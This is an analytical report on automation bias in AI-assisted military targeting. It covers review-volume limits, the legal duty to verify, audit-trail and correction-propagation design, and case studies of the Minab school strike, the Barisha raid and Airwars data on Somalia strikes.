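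Explanations help when they make checking easier. In maze-solving experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), people relied less on wrong answers if the explanation let them verify the route with little effort. The equivalent for a detector would be a button that opens the original frame, a second sensor's view and the last five images of the site. An analyst can judge these images directly, whereas a heat map on a blurred truck gives them nothing to verify.

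Training has mixed results. The Skitka and Mosier group found in 2000 that teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. During training, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) exposed some of their 24 participants to failures of an automated fault-diagnosis aid. Those participants later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not always enough. Letting analysts see the detector fail on local imagery may thus help more than a lecture about bias, though neither makes up for missing evidence.

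Limits on volume affect the conditions most directly, because they determine how long a reviewer has for each check. A cell of 20 people working ten hours a day can make 400 half-hour checks. US Army leaders hoped for a thousand decisions an hour, which would give the cell 10,000 in that day, 25 times as many. Some of these would be quick dismissals. In the invented example, a reviewer could spend 20 seconds on each of the 288 alarms and then half an hour on each of the 125 or so that remained. This would take about 64 hours, compared with 144 if every alarm got half an hour.

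Commanders will resist a limit because it delays the review of real launchers. If the cell examines only 400 detections a day, some launchers will fire while their detections are still in the queue. The limit is easier to justify for fixed sites, which will still be there the next day, than for mobile launchers. No published trial appears to have measured how many misidentifications such a limit prevents in a headquarters, so the argument for it relies on arithmetic and on studies of hurried reading in other fields.

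### The legal duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of civilians in war, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't one. Under other articles, people count as civilians in case of doubt, and a building normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or school, is presumed not to be in military use. The United States and Israel haven't joined the treaty, but both accept a duty under customary law to take feasible precautions.

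States generally read "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. The treaty doesn't set a minimum checking time or a required precision, and it doesn't require a human to look at the image. A pilot under fire may lawfully check less than a planner who has a week.

This makes it hard to defend a 20-second check of a fixed site when a half-hour check was possible. Having 1,000 targets to check may not excuse the haste, because the commander or a superior chose to attack that many that week. If self-imposed haste were a sufficient excuse, an army could escape the duty to check by buying faster software. A state could still argue that the urgency was real because each delay let the enemy fire, and a court would have to examine the circumstances of that week to decide.

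The duty also covers the system that informs each decision. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating information on targets. By that standard, it would be hard to justify using a detector in a new region without measuring how often its alarms are wrong there, at least where measuring was possible. American forces also practise target vetting, a check of the intelligence behind a proposed target.

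US Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023, requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for realistic testing and for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. The directive covers weapons that suggest targets to an operator, but not systems that aren't weapons, so a decision-support platform such as Maven appears to fall outside it even when its output leads to a strike. The directive doesn't generally require a person to select every target. Defense One attributes such a rule to Pentagon policy, but the rule would have to come from other orders.

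A group of government experts (GGE on LAWS) has been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Under its *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, states should "implement measures to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias" (over-reliance on machines). The text lists this separately from states' legal obligations. The line doesn't specify any measures, although a neighbouring paragraph calls for realistic testing and operator training. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, treats automation bias as a threat to meaningful human control.

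The text also covers only weapons that identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Nobody validates such a weapon's individual detections, so automation bias can arise mainly when a commander decides where and when to switch it on. The text does not cover an analyst reviewing detections in Maven, but the Political Declaration on military AI, a non-binding, US-led document, does.

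The wording kept changing. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists another version of the text from June 2026 and a final report, which the group adopted by consensus on 4 September. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, says in a transcript from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the agreed elements include a requirement of control and human judgment and a broad range of measures to reduce risk. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others weakened the draft, and references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were removed. Its list of deletions does not include automation bias, which suggests but doesn't prove that the line on automation bias survived.

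The losses matter for validation because a reviewer who can't trace a detection to its source, or learn how reliable it is, has little to check it against. States also disagree about what they kept. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey declared on the day of adoption that the references to control and human judgment set no standard beyond existing law and don't require constant direct control. Russia wants each state to choose its own form of control.

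Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the convention's review conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

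European civilian law is more specific about who must act. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and the companies that provide them must enable the people overseeing them to be aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the act divides responsibility for this bias unequally between providers and the organisations that use their systems. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but the organisation using the system decides how many cases each reviewer gets and what happens to a reviewer who rejects the system's output. The act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

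## What an audit trail must record

If a reviewer approves a wrong detection and a strike follows, investigators have to find out whether the fault lay in the detector, the display, the review or a later copy of the entry. Participants' memories are a weak source. Several sailors on the Vincennes remembered the Iranian airliner as thousands of feet lower than it was when the missiles hit it, and the inquiry could correct them only by using the ship's recordings.

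An audit trail is the linked record that runs from a sensor reading to a decision. It has to hold more than a system log, the list of events a program writes as it runs, such as "user 114 opened item 8812 at 06:14:07". Such a log rarely includes the picture the user saw or the reason for the user's decision. Provenance, the recorded origin of a piece of information and of every change made to it, would connect the label "launcher" to a drone's video, but it would not cover an officer who read the label and decided to do nothing. An explanation of a model's output, such as a heat map, concerns why the software chose a label. Investigators don't need one to establish that an analyst accepted the label after four seconds.

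To test an audit trail, an army could give it to an investigator who has the right clearance but wasn't there and can't interview anyone. The investigator should be able to reconstruct

- what the sensor recorded,
- what the software reported,
- what the person saw and did, and
- what happened to any later corrections.

### The fields

| Stage | What to record | What an investigator can then check |
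|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Original image or video, time, position and angle of the camera | Whether the object was recognisable, and whether the coordinates were right |
| Software | Model version, threshold, label, score and rejected alternatives | Whether the software gives the same answer again, and how close the choice was |
| Display | The screen as the reviewer saw it | Which evidence the reviewer had in view |
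| Review | Reviewer, time spent, other material opened, action and reason | Whether there was time for the check that the reviewer reported |
| Later use | Links to every database entry, report and decision that used the detection, and to every correction | Who relied on the detection, and what they could have known |

If the army keeps the original image and the exact model version, investigators can run the software again and recover all of its scores, including those below the threshold. A second run on different hardware may give slightly different numbers, so the army should still save the original score of every detection the software displayed.

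Recorded times are useful only if the clocks agree. If a workstation's clock is two minutes fast, a correction made at 09:19 will appear to come after a decision made at 09:20.

The links in an audit trail have to work in both directions. After a strike, investigators start from the decision and work back to the image. Developers who discover that a model version mislabels farm trailers as launchers need to find every "launcher" detection from that version that is still on a target list.

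### A farm vehicle labelled as a launcher

In an invented case, at 06:10 a drone films a tractor pulling a trailer loaded with irrigation pipes. The detector scores each label separately and gives 0.64 to "missile launcher" and 0.61 to "truck". The day before, someone at headquarters lowered the threshold from 0.7 to 0.6, so the detection appears on screen. At 06:14 an analyst opens it for 11 seconds and accepts the label, and at 07:05 a planner copies the entry to a strike list. At 07:40 a second analyst, watching video from another drone, sees people unloading the pipes in a field and changes the database entry to "farm vehicle". The strike list keeps the old label, and at 09:20 an aircraft bombs the trailer.

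Suppose the investigators have every field except the record of what the analyst's screen displayed. They play the first drone's video and find that anyone can recognise the pipes from the eighth second onwards. The analyst looked for 11 seconds and accepted the label, which seems careless.

There are still two explanations. The analyst may have had the whole video available and not played it, which would be automation bias, because better evidence was easy to get. Or the network may have been slow and the viewer loaded only one cropped frame, in which the pipes looked like a launch tube. More training or more time might help in the first case. In the second, the army needs to repair the viewer, and if it retrains the analyst instead, the next analyst will make the same mistake. A saved copy of the screen would show which explanation is right. After several months and thousands of similar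 items, the analyst probably wouldn't remember.

Other gaps would leave different questions open.

| Missing field | Explanations that remain possible |
|---|---|
| Camera position and angle | The software mislabelled the trailer, or it correctly found a launcher on the next farm and miscalculated the coordinates |
| Threshold | The detector had always shown alarms this weak, or the new setting let this one through |
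| Rejected alternatives | The software was almost undecided between "launcher" and "truck", or it found nothing else plausible |
| Link between strike list and database | The planners never received the correction, or they saw it and kept the target anyway |

Even the complete record doesn't show a single cause, because the old threshold, a working viewer or a correction that reached the strike list would each have prevented the strike. The investigators or a court must judge who should answer for it.

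### Making later changes visible

The people an inquiry might blame may also be able to edit the records. Engineers can detect such edits with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number. The same file always gives the same number, and changing one character gives a completely different one. For a good hash function, such as the widely used SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same number.

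Each record carries the hash of the one before it:

*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1) ‖ *r*(*i*))

Here *r*(*i*) is the content of record *i*, *H* is the hash function, *h*(*i*) is the resulting hash, and ‖ means that the software joins the two items end to end before hashing them. The first record uses a fixed starting value, *h*(0).

In a toy version, the starting value is 1, and *H* multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new record and keeps the remainder after division by 97. The three records are the score in hundredths (64), the seconds the analyst had the item open (11) and the seconds the approving officer had it open (45).

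- *h*(1): 7 × 1 + 64 = 71, remainder 71
- *h*(2): 7 × 71 + 11 = 508, remainder 23
- *h*(3): 7 × 23 + 45 = 206, remainder 12

If someone changes the analyst's 11 seconds to 240, the second hash becomes 58 and the third becomes 63. An inspector who knows the last hash used to be 12 can see that someone has altered the log. The toy function is too weak for real use, because changing 11 to 108 would leave the hashes unchanged. SHA-256 is designed to make such a substitute impossible to find in practice.

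A forger who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash after the altered record so that the log looks consistent. The unit therefore has to send its latest hash, perhaps every hour, to an office it doesn't control. The only records a forger can then alter without being caught are those made since the last delivery.

Video is too large to copy into each record, so the record can hold the video's hash instead. If someone swaps the video, the new file's hash won't match the recorded one. If someone deletes the video, the hash remains as evidence that a file existed, but nobody can recover the video from it.

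Hashes cannot detect a record that was false when it was entered. If an analyst enters "checked against radar" without having looked at the radar, the hash chain will preserve the false statement. Hashes also cannot reveal omissions, such as a warning that an officer received by telephone and nobody wrote down.

Comparing separate records can expose some omissions. For example, if a drone sent 18,000 frames and the detector's log lists 17,100, then 900 frames are unaccounted for. Digital signatures can tie each entry to one person's key, but entries a colleague makes at that person's unlocked workstation will be signed with the same key.

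### Sending corrections to every copy

In the farm case, the second analyst corrected the database 100 minutes before the strike. By then the detection was also on the strike list, and it could have been in a daily count of launchers, an intelligence report, a language model's summary of that report and a folder of training images. A correction doesn't help people who rely on uncorrected copies. A new finding can also fail to reach the main record, as reportedly happened with an analyst's note about the school at Minab.

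To prevent this, the software has to give every detection a permanent identifier that stays with each copy. Any system that takes a copy registers with the source. Whoever corrects a detection adds a new entry instead of overwriting the old one, and the source keeps sending that entry to each registered system until that system confirms receipt. If an analyst counted the detection in a total, such as "seven launchers in the district", someone has to recalculate the total. People who have already made a decision based on the detection need a direct message, since they may never look at that map symbol again.

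A correction can be lost when it is passed from one system to the next. If it has to go through five systems in turn and each forwards 95% of corrections, the chance that it gets through all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. A safer design also has the strike-planning software look up the detection's identifier in the source system shortly before an attack and hold the order if the label has changed.

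The old entry must stay readable, because investigators need to know what an officer could have known at 09:20. Each entry also needs both the time of the observation and the time someone entered it. If the second analyst had seen the pipes at 07:40 but entered the correction only at 09:30, a record with just the first time would make it look as if the officer had ignored the correction.

Corrections can be wrong too, and an intruder could protect real launchers by relabelling them as tractors. A correction therefore needs the same fields as the original detection, including the evidence and the name of the person who made it.

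### Objections to detailed records

The storage an audit trail needs is manageable. Ten thousand detections a day with 5 kilobytes of text each come to 50 megabytes, and a half-megabyte screenshot for each adds 5 gigabytes. Video takes up far more space. A drone that sends 5 megabits a second produces 54 gigabytes a day, so 100 drones flying around the clock would produce about 2,000 terabytes a year. This would fit on a hundred large hard disks, though cameras that film whole towns produce much more. An army could keep all the imagery behind its targets and delete most of the rest after some weeks. It should keep a random sample of the rest so that it can still check for objects the machine missed.

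Analysts' time is scarcer than disk space. If typing a reason takes 20 seconds, doing so for 1,000 items takes more than five hours. The software can record the version, the times and the screen automatically, and a headquarters could ask for written reasons only when a detection enters a target file or a reviewer disagrees with the software.

A more serious objection is that a spy who stole a complete audit trail would learn which sensors watched which places and where the detector fails. Linking the records makes such a theft more damaging. The army can reduce this risk by storing secret material separately and putting only an identifier in the main record. An investigator would then see that an intercepted call supported the label, but would need further permission to read it. Outsiders could receive totals, such as the share of detections that reviewers reject, without learning about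 any single target. Only an inspector with full access can tell whether the army is keeping something secret for security or to avoid embarrassment.

Units at the front lose their connections or switch off their radios to avoid being found. They can still write hash-linked records locally and send them later, but if the enemy destroys the equipment first, the records since the last transmission are lost. A disconnected unit also can't receive corrections, but its display can show how old its information is, so that the commander knows, for example, that the label "launcher" was last updated six hours ago.

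Staff may also behave differently when they know that someone can examine every action. They may paste the same safe phrase into each reason field, leave out their doubts or settle difficult cases by telephone. But people in the automation experiments by Skitka and Mosier's group made fewer errors when they expected to answer for their accuracy. Civil aviation encourages crews to admit mistakes partly by separating safety reports from punishment. An army can do this for near misses, but it can't promise the same protection after a strike that may have been a crime, and staff will know that when they write their entries.

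Software can record when an analyst opens and closes an item, but not how much of the time in between they spend looking at it. An analyst who has an item open for five minutes may have spent four of them talking to a colleague. The time open is still an upper limit on the time spent looking, so an item that was open for 11 seconds can't have had a half-hour check on that screen. To learn how carefully analysts look while an item is open, a headquarters needs another method, such as planting errors.

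### Rules on record-keeping

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, including that systems should be "traceable". Under this principle, relevant personnel should understand the technology and how people operate it, with "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". Such documentation would help an investigator learn how developers trained the detector in the farm case, but the principle doesn't expressly require a record of what the analyst saw.

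The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* repeats much of that wording. The United States developed the declaration, and states unveiled it in The Hague in February 2023, according to an article of the same name from the Lieber Institute (2023) at West Point. By that November, 47 states had endorsed it, as Vergun (2023) reported in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*. The declaration calls on them to develop military AI with methods, data sources and documentation that their own defence personnel can audit. They also undertake to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out its measures, and each state can decide what is appropriate. The auditing measure covers how a system is developed, so a state could comply with it fully without recording individual detections.

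Britain's rules are more detailed. JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), explicitly covers software that detects and identifies objects in surveillance. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones. Staff must record the provenance of data "from the point of collection to ingestion by the AI" and keep all data that influences the output under version control. They must also label products made with AI, much as NGA labels intelligence "machine-generated". When software advises an operator, staff should identify other sources of information and their origins, which could help expose false corroboration.

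In the farm case, the British duty to record provenance would cover the drone's video only until the software read it. The wrong label, the 11-second review and the outdated strike list all came later. The public version of JSP 936 does not require a log of each output or each reviewer's action, although internal policies that it leaves out may do so. Its cover note also describes the requirements as in many ways an "ideal end state", and teams that cannot yet meet them are to understand the risk and plan how to comply.

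American intelligence agencies have separate standards for written analysis. Intelligence Community Directive 206 requires analysts to cite their sources so that readers can find the original reports, and Directive 203 requires them to describe how reliable the sources are and to separate evidence from judgment. A report that called the trailer a launcher should have cited the detection or the database entry behind it. A detection shown as a dot on a map probably doesn't count as an analytic product, so the standards may not apply until someone writes about it.

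Two bills in the US Senate would require records of use. One, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June 2026, calls for records of "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" that are detailed enough for a review after an attack. The bill doesn't define "decision logic", which for a learned detector might mean the model version and threshold, or an explanation that nobody can reliably produce. It also doesn't mention recording what the screen displayed or the delivery of corrections.

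Schiff's bill would require records to be kept for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to generate, prioritise or recommend targets. Maven may not count as a weapon system, in which case this duty would not cover it. Senior officials would also have to verify before deployment that a system has "secure logging to enable traceability". Semi-autonomous weapons, for which a person selects the targets, would be exempt from that review but would still be subject to the record-keeping duty.

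Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* has nearly the same clause on records. It covers any "artificial intelligence capability" as well as autonomous weapons, so it seems to include Maven, but it requires the records only "to the maximum extent practicable". Kelly's bill would also set up a central collection of incident reports, modelled on aviation safety reporting. Staff would have to report cases in which AI selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody attacked it. The near miss at the farm might have qualified for reporting if the second analyst's correction had reached the planners in time.

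Both record-keeping clauses are meant for reviews after an attack. An army could probably comply with them without keeping rejected detections or unflagged images, but it needs both to measure how often its reviewers and detectors are wrong.

A House bill would require commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Inspectors could check compliance only if the records showed where the second source got its information, since a report written by a person may rest on the same AI detection.

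| Rule | Is it binding? | Does it require a record of each detection and review? | Who may inspect the records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's "traceable" principle | As department policy, not as a statute | Not expressly | Relevant department personnel |
| Political Declaration | No | No | Each state's own defence personnel |
| JSP 936 | Within the ministry, though teams can adapt requirements they can't meet | No | Officials inside the ministry, who receive yearly statements backed by "auditable evidence" |
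| US intelligence sourcing standards | Within the intelligence agencies | Only of the sources behind written analysis | Cleared readers and the agencies' own reviewers |
| Schiff's bill | Not law | Yes, for the weapons it covers | Department staff with the necessary clearance |
| Kelly's bill | Not law | Yes, where practicable | The department, with classified briefings for congressional defence committees |

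Kelly also added a provision on human authority over lethal force to the annual defence bill, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. It is unclear from their account whether the provision includes the clause on records. As of mid-November 2026, Congress still had to negotiate and pass the bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

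The EU's AI Act, a civilian law, is a closer model for military rules. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features must keep logs that include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

Little is known about what armed forces record in practice. Each major organisation in Britain's Ministry of Defence has appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance with the ministry's AI principles, according to UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*, but these appointments don't show that anyone is saving what analysts see on their screens. Oliverio reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found funding had ended for a platform that was to hold data on civilian harm. She adds that the ability to tell whether AI contributed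 to a mistaken strike is limited.

Researchers outside government have the same difficulty. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, write that it is hard to identify the precise role of an AI decision support system in a particular use of force without privileged access. No armed force appears to have published a complete audit trail for even one machine detection, even in redacted form.

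## What is known from real strikes

Without published audit trails, outsiders have to reconstruct strikes from satellite images, survivors' accounts and anonymous officials' statements to reporters. The most closely examined strike involving Maven hit a school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of Operation Epic Fury.

### The school at Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Military Times reports at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died. Human Rights Watch matched some names on lists of the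 dead with body bags and caskets. All these figures are minimums, so they don't contradict each other.

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame, but weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, which carried out the strike, ordered a Pentagon inquiry in March. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it by early December 2026.

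The main official finding made public therefore comes from the United Nations. In September its fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. That standard is lower than the proof required at a trial. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council as having achieved nothing.

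### How the site stayed on the target list

Anyone can buy satellite images of Minab, so the site's history is well documented. In 2013 the school and the neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard formed a single compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to a CNN investigation reported in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Amnesty International also says the dividing wall went up between 2013 and 2016, while Bloomberg says the work was finished by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had its own website, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

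The American account comes almost entirely from unnamed officials, who say an intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the main target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a June 2026 report on how this could happen. The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs both systems, did not directly address these faults when Bloomberg asked.

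Connecting the databases would have delivered the analyst's note, but someone would still have had to read it and change the entry from "military" to "school".

Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. What they checked isn't public. A reviewer who only confirmed that the coordinates fell on the right roof would have found nothing wrong, because the coordinates were correct.

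Old imagery may have contributed to the strike. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, the New York Times reported that targeting staff had used images about seven years old that did not show the school. But images that old would have been taken in about 2019, when the school's walls and football pitch were already there. The images may have been older than reported, or too coarse to show these features. It is also possible that the walls were visible and nobody asked what they meant, in which case newer images might not have helped.

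CNN reported a more serious claim in July. Three sources told it that senior officers had bypassed warnings that the intelligence behind the target list was out of date, according to Common Dreams. The sources attributed this to "expediency". Analysts could not update all the entries before the war began. If this is right, commanders could have known that some entries were probably wrong, even without knowing about the school. They could have postponed strikes on the sites with the oldest entries, though this would have given Iran time to respond.

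It is also unclear whether Minab went through target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence. Central Command reviewed its targets before the attack, but no one has confirmed that it asked for vetting. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign, but normal practice isn't evidence of what Central Command did. If the target was vetted, the check missed a school with a website, which would reflect worse on the procedure than if vetting had been skipped.

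### The pace of the first day

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Planners had chosen the targets beforehand, so this figure doesn't measure how long anyone had to review each one. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's account, reports that staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days after negotiations with Iran collapsed.

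The deadline alone doesn't explain why nobody looked the building up. Twenty people working ten hours a day could check each of 1,000 targets for half an hour in two and a half days, and Central Command could presumably have found more people. However, the same staff may also have been choosing weapons and writing orders. The entry had been wrong for about a decade, so most of the chances to correct it came in peacetime.

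Even if only one in every 1,000 entries on a target list is out of date, a force that strikes 1,000 of the sites has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of hitting at least one that is no longer military. Minab alone therefore cannot show whether the database was generally bad. Other errors may have gone unnoticed, because a mistaken strike on an empty warehouse attracts far less attention than one on a school.

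### Human error or reliance on software

Early reports treated Minab as a failure of human record-keeping. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States at fault, but investigators did not yet know why staff had used outdated information or who had failed to verify it. A week later, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed the analysts who build target lists. They thought software was less likely to make this mistake because it can compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel.

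Much of that account describes what normally happens. The compound "would have been" a target selected in advance, and reviewers would have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would have asked for software to compare images, but Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had. They also said that officials had failed to recognise the changes in the images. Later reports correct this. At least one analyst recognised the changes, but the information then got lost.

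Bloomberg's September account relies on officials directly involved in the inquiry. They agreed that the intelligence was outdated, but added that some people at Central Command had relied too heavily on the AI in the Maven Smart System and had expected it to flag old or inconsistent information. The officials could not explain why those people had expected this. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes.

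Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is responsible for the data, but said users often expect more of such software than the contract promises.

The March and September accounts can both be true. People created the outdated entry and failed to correct it, and some of their colleagues may later have skipped a check because they thought the software was doing it. The September account deserves more weight because its sources were closer to the evidence and had six more months of it. But they said only that "some personnel" had relied on Maven too much, which doesn't establish that the people who handled the Minab entry did. Officials may also prefer to share the blame with a contractor, and Palantir has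 an interest in avoiding it.

If the people who handled the entry did expect a warning, they took its absence as reassurance. That would be an error of omission rather than acceptance of a wrong output from the machine. It would also count as automation bias under the test Jovchevski and colleagues propose, because anyone with an internet connection could easily have found contrary evidence.

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, which suggests that the software previously had no such check or only a weaker one. A person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some anomalies but did not say how many it had missed. Users who earlier relied on Maven for a warning it may not have been able to give could therefore rely too much on the new function.

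Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the target, and their confidence in the military label reportedly stayed high throughout. If they all took the label from the same database entry, their agreement did not independently confirm it.

The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams check that targets are military and help draw up no-strike lists that include schools, according to Michigan Public (2026). Defense secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by about 90%, including a cut at Central Command from ten people to one. Nobody from the teams reviewed the Minab target, partly because commanders had decided not to involve them in planning. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory, and officials did not know whether one would have caught the mistake.

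Few critics with inside experience have given their names. Wes Bryant, a former adviser at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, said that nobody had verified what was on the ground, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. He has relevant expertise but also a stake, since the center was among the units that lost staff. Jack Shanahan, who once ran Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs.

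### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, at Barisha in northwestern Syria. Helicopters fired on a vehicle about 300 metres away, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third man in the vehicle, Barakat, lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. He told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press.

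*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, links this strike to Project Maven. Most American surveillance was pointed at the compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack.

According to this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and people judged it to be a threat. The commander must have based that judgment on other evidence or on an assumption about anyone who drove near the raid that night. Shabibi calls the strike "AI-powered", which suggests a larger role for the software than the one he describes. Still, without the detection, the men might well have driven home unharmed, unless a human observer had also seen the vehicle.

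The American military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

The claim about Maven is less firmly established than the deaths. It comes from Katrina Manson's book, which was published more than six years after the raid. Barakat's story comes from his interviews with NPR, and he could not have known what had drawn attention to his vehicle. To confirm the link, an investigator would need to match the time and coordinates of the detection to the attack.

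The case matters because better detection can lead to more wrongful strikes even if every detection is correct. Suppose 100 civilian vehicles pass close to raids. Observers notice 60 of them and wrongly judge 5% of those to be hostile, which leads to three mistaken strikes. With a detector's help they notice 90 and misjudge the same share, so the expected number of mistaken strikes rises to 4.5. The extra detections could also save lives, for example by revealing a real attacker or a bystander near a target. Which effect is larger depends on how well people judge what the software has found.

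### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Manson reports that Maven's software arrived at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars compared the two years before that date with the two years after. The figures here come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes the article in The Intercept. Only the deaths per strike are calculated from the other figures.

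| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The Intercept's title, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate about the order of events, but most of the increase corresponds to the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to more strikes and 19 to more deaths per strike. Maven may still have led to some of the additional strikes, because one of its purposes was to find more targets faster.

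The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. If 1 in 7 means 9 of the 64 strikes and 1 in 5 means 31 of the 153, the share rose by about 6 percentage points, with a 95% range from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 17.

### What Airwars counts

Airwars collects claims of strikes from American and Somali media, military statements, other monitoring groups, freedom of information requests and Somali posts on Twitter, according to *Back Again* (2023), a study that used its data. Of the 329 likely American strikes in that study, US Africa Command (AFRICOM) had claimed 245, or about three quarters, and the rest depend on other sources. In a typical doubtful case, in the town of El Adde, a single source blamed an American drone for injuring three to five civilians (Airwars, 2018). Airwars lists the number killed as unknown and grades the harm as "contested".

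Forces other than the US were also bombing Somalia. Horn Diplomat cites a UN analysis of 74 air strikes between January 2016 and October 2017, of which 14 were "US supported". Witnesses may not be able to tell whose aircraft carried out a strike.

The military's own count is no better as a baseline. At one point AFRICOM acknowledged two civilian deaths in Somalia, while Airwars thought the true number could be as much as 6,800 percent higher, or about 138, according to Somaliland Current. Experts told The Intercept (2019) that looser strike rules made it easier to count dead civilians as combatants, which may explain part of the gap. Local reports can err in the other direction if relatives or officials describe a fighter as a civilian. Airwars' totals could also have risen after 2017 simply because journalists and human rights groups were paying more attention to Somalia.

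### Changes in the rules

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". This removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, according to The Intercept (2020). Before the change, American forces could usually attack only those suspected members of the militant group al-Shabaab who threatened the United States. Afterwards they could attack anyone they judged to be a member, with less coordination between agencies, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*.

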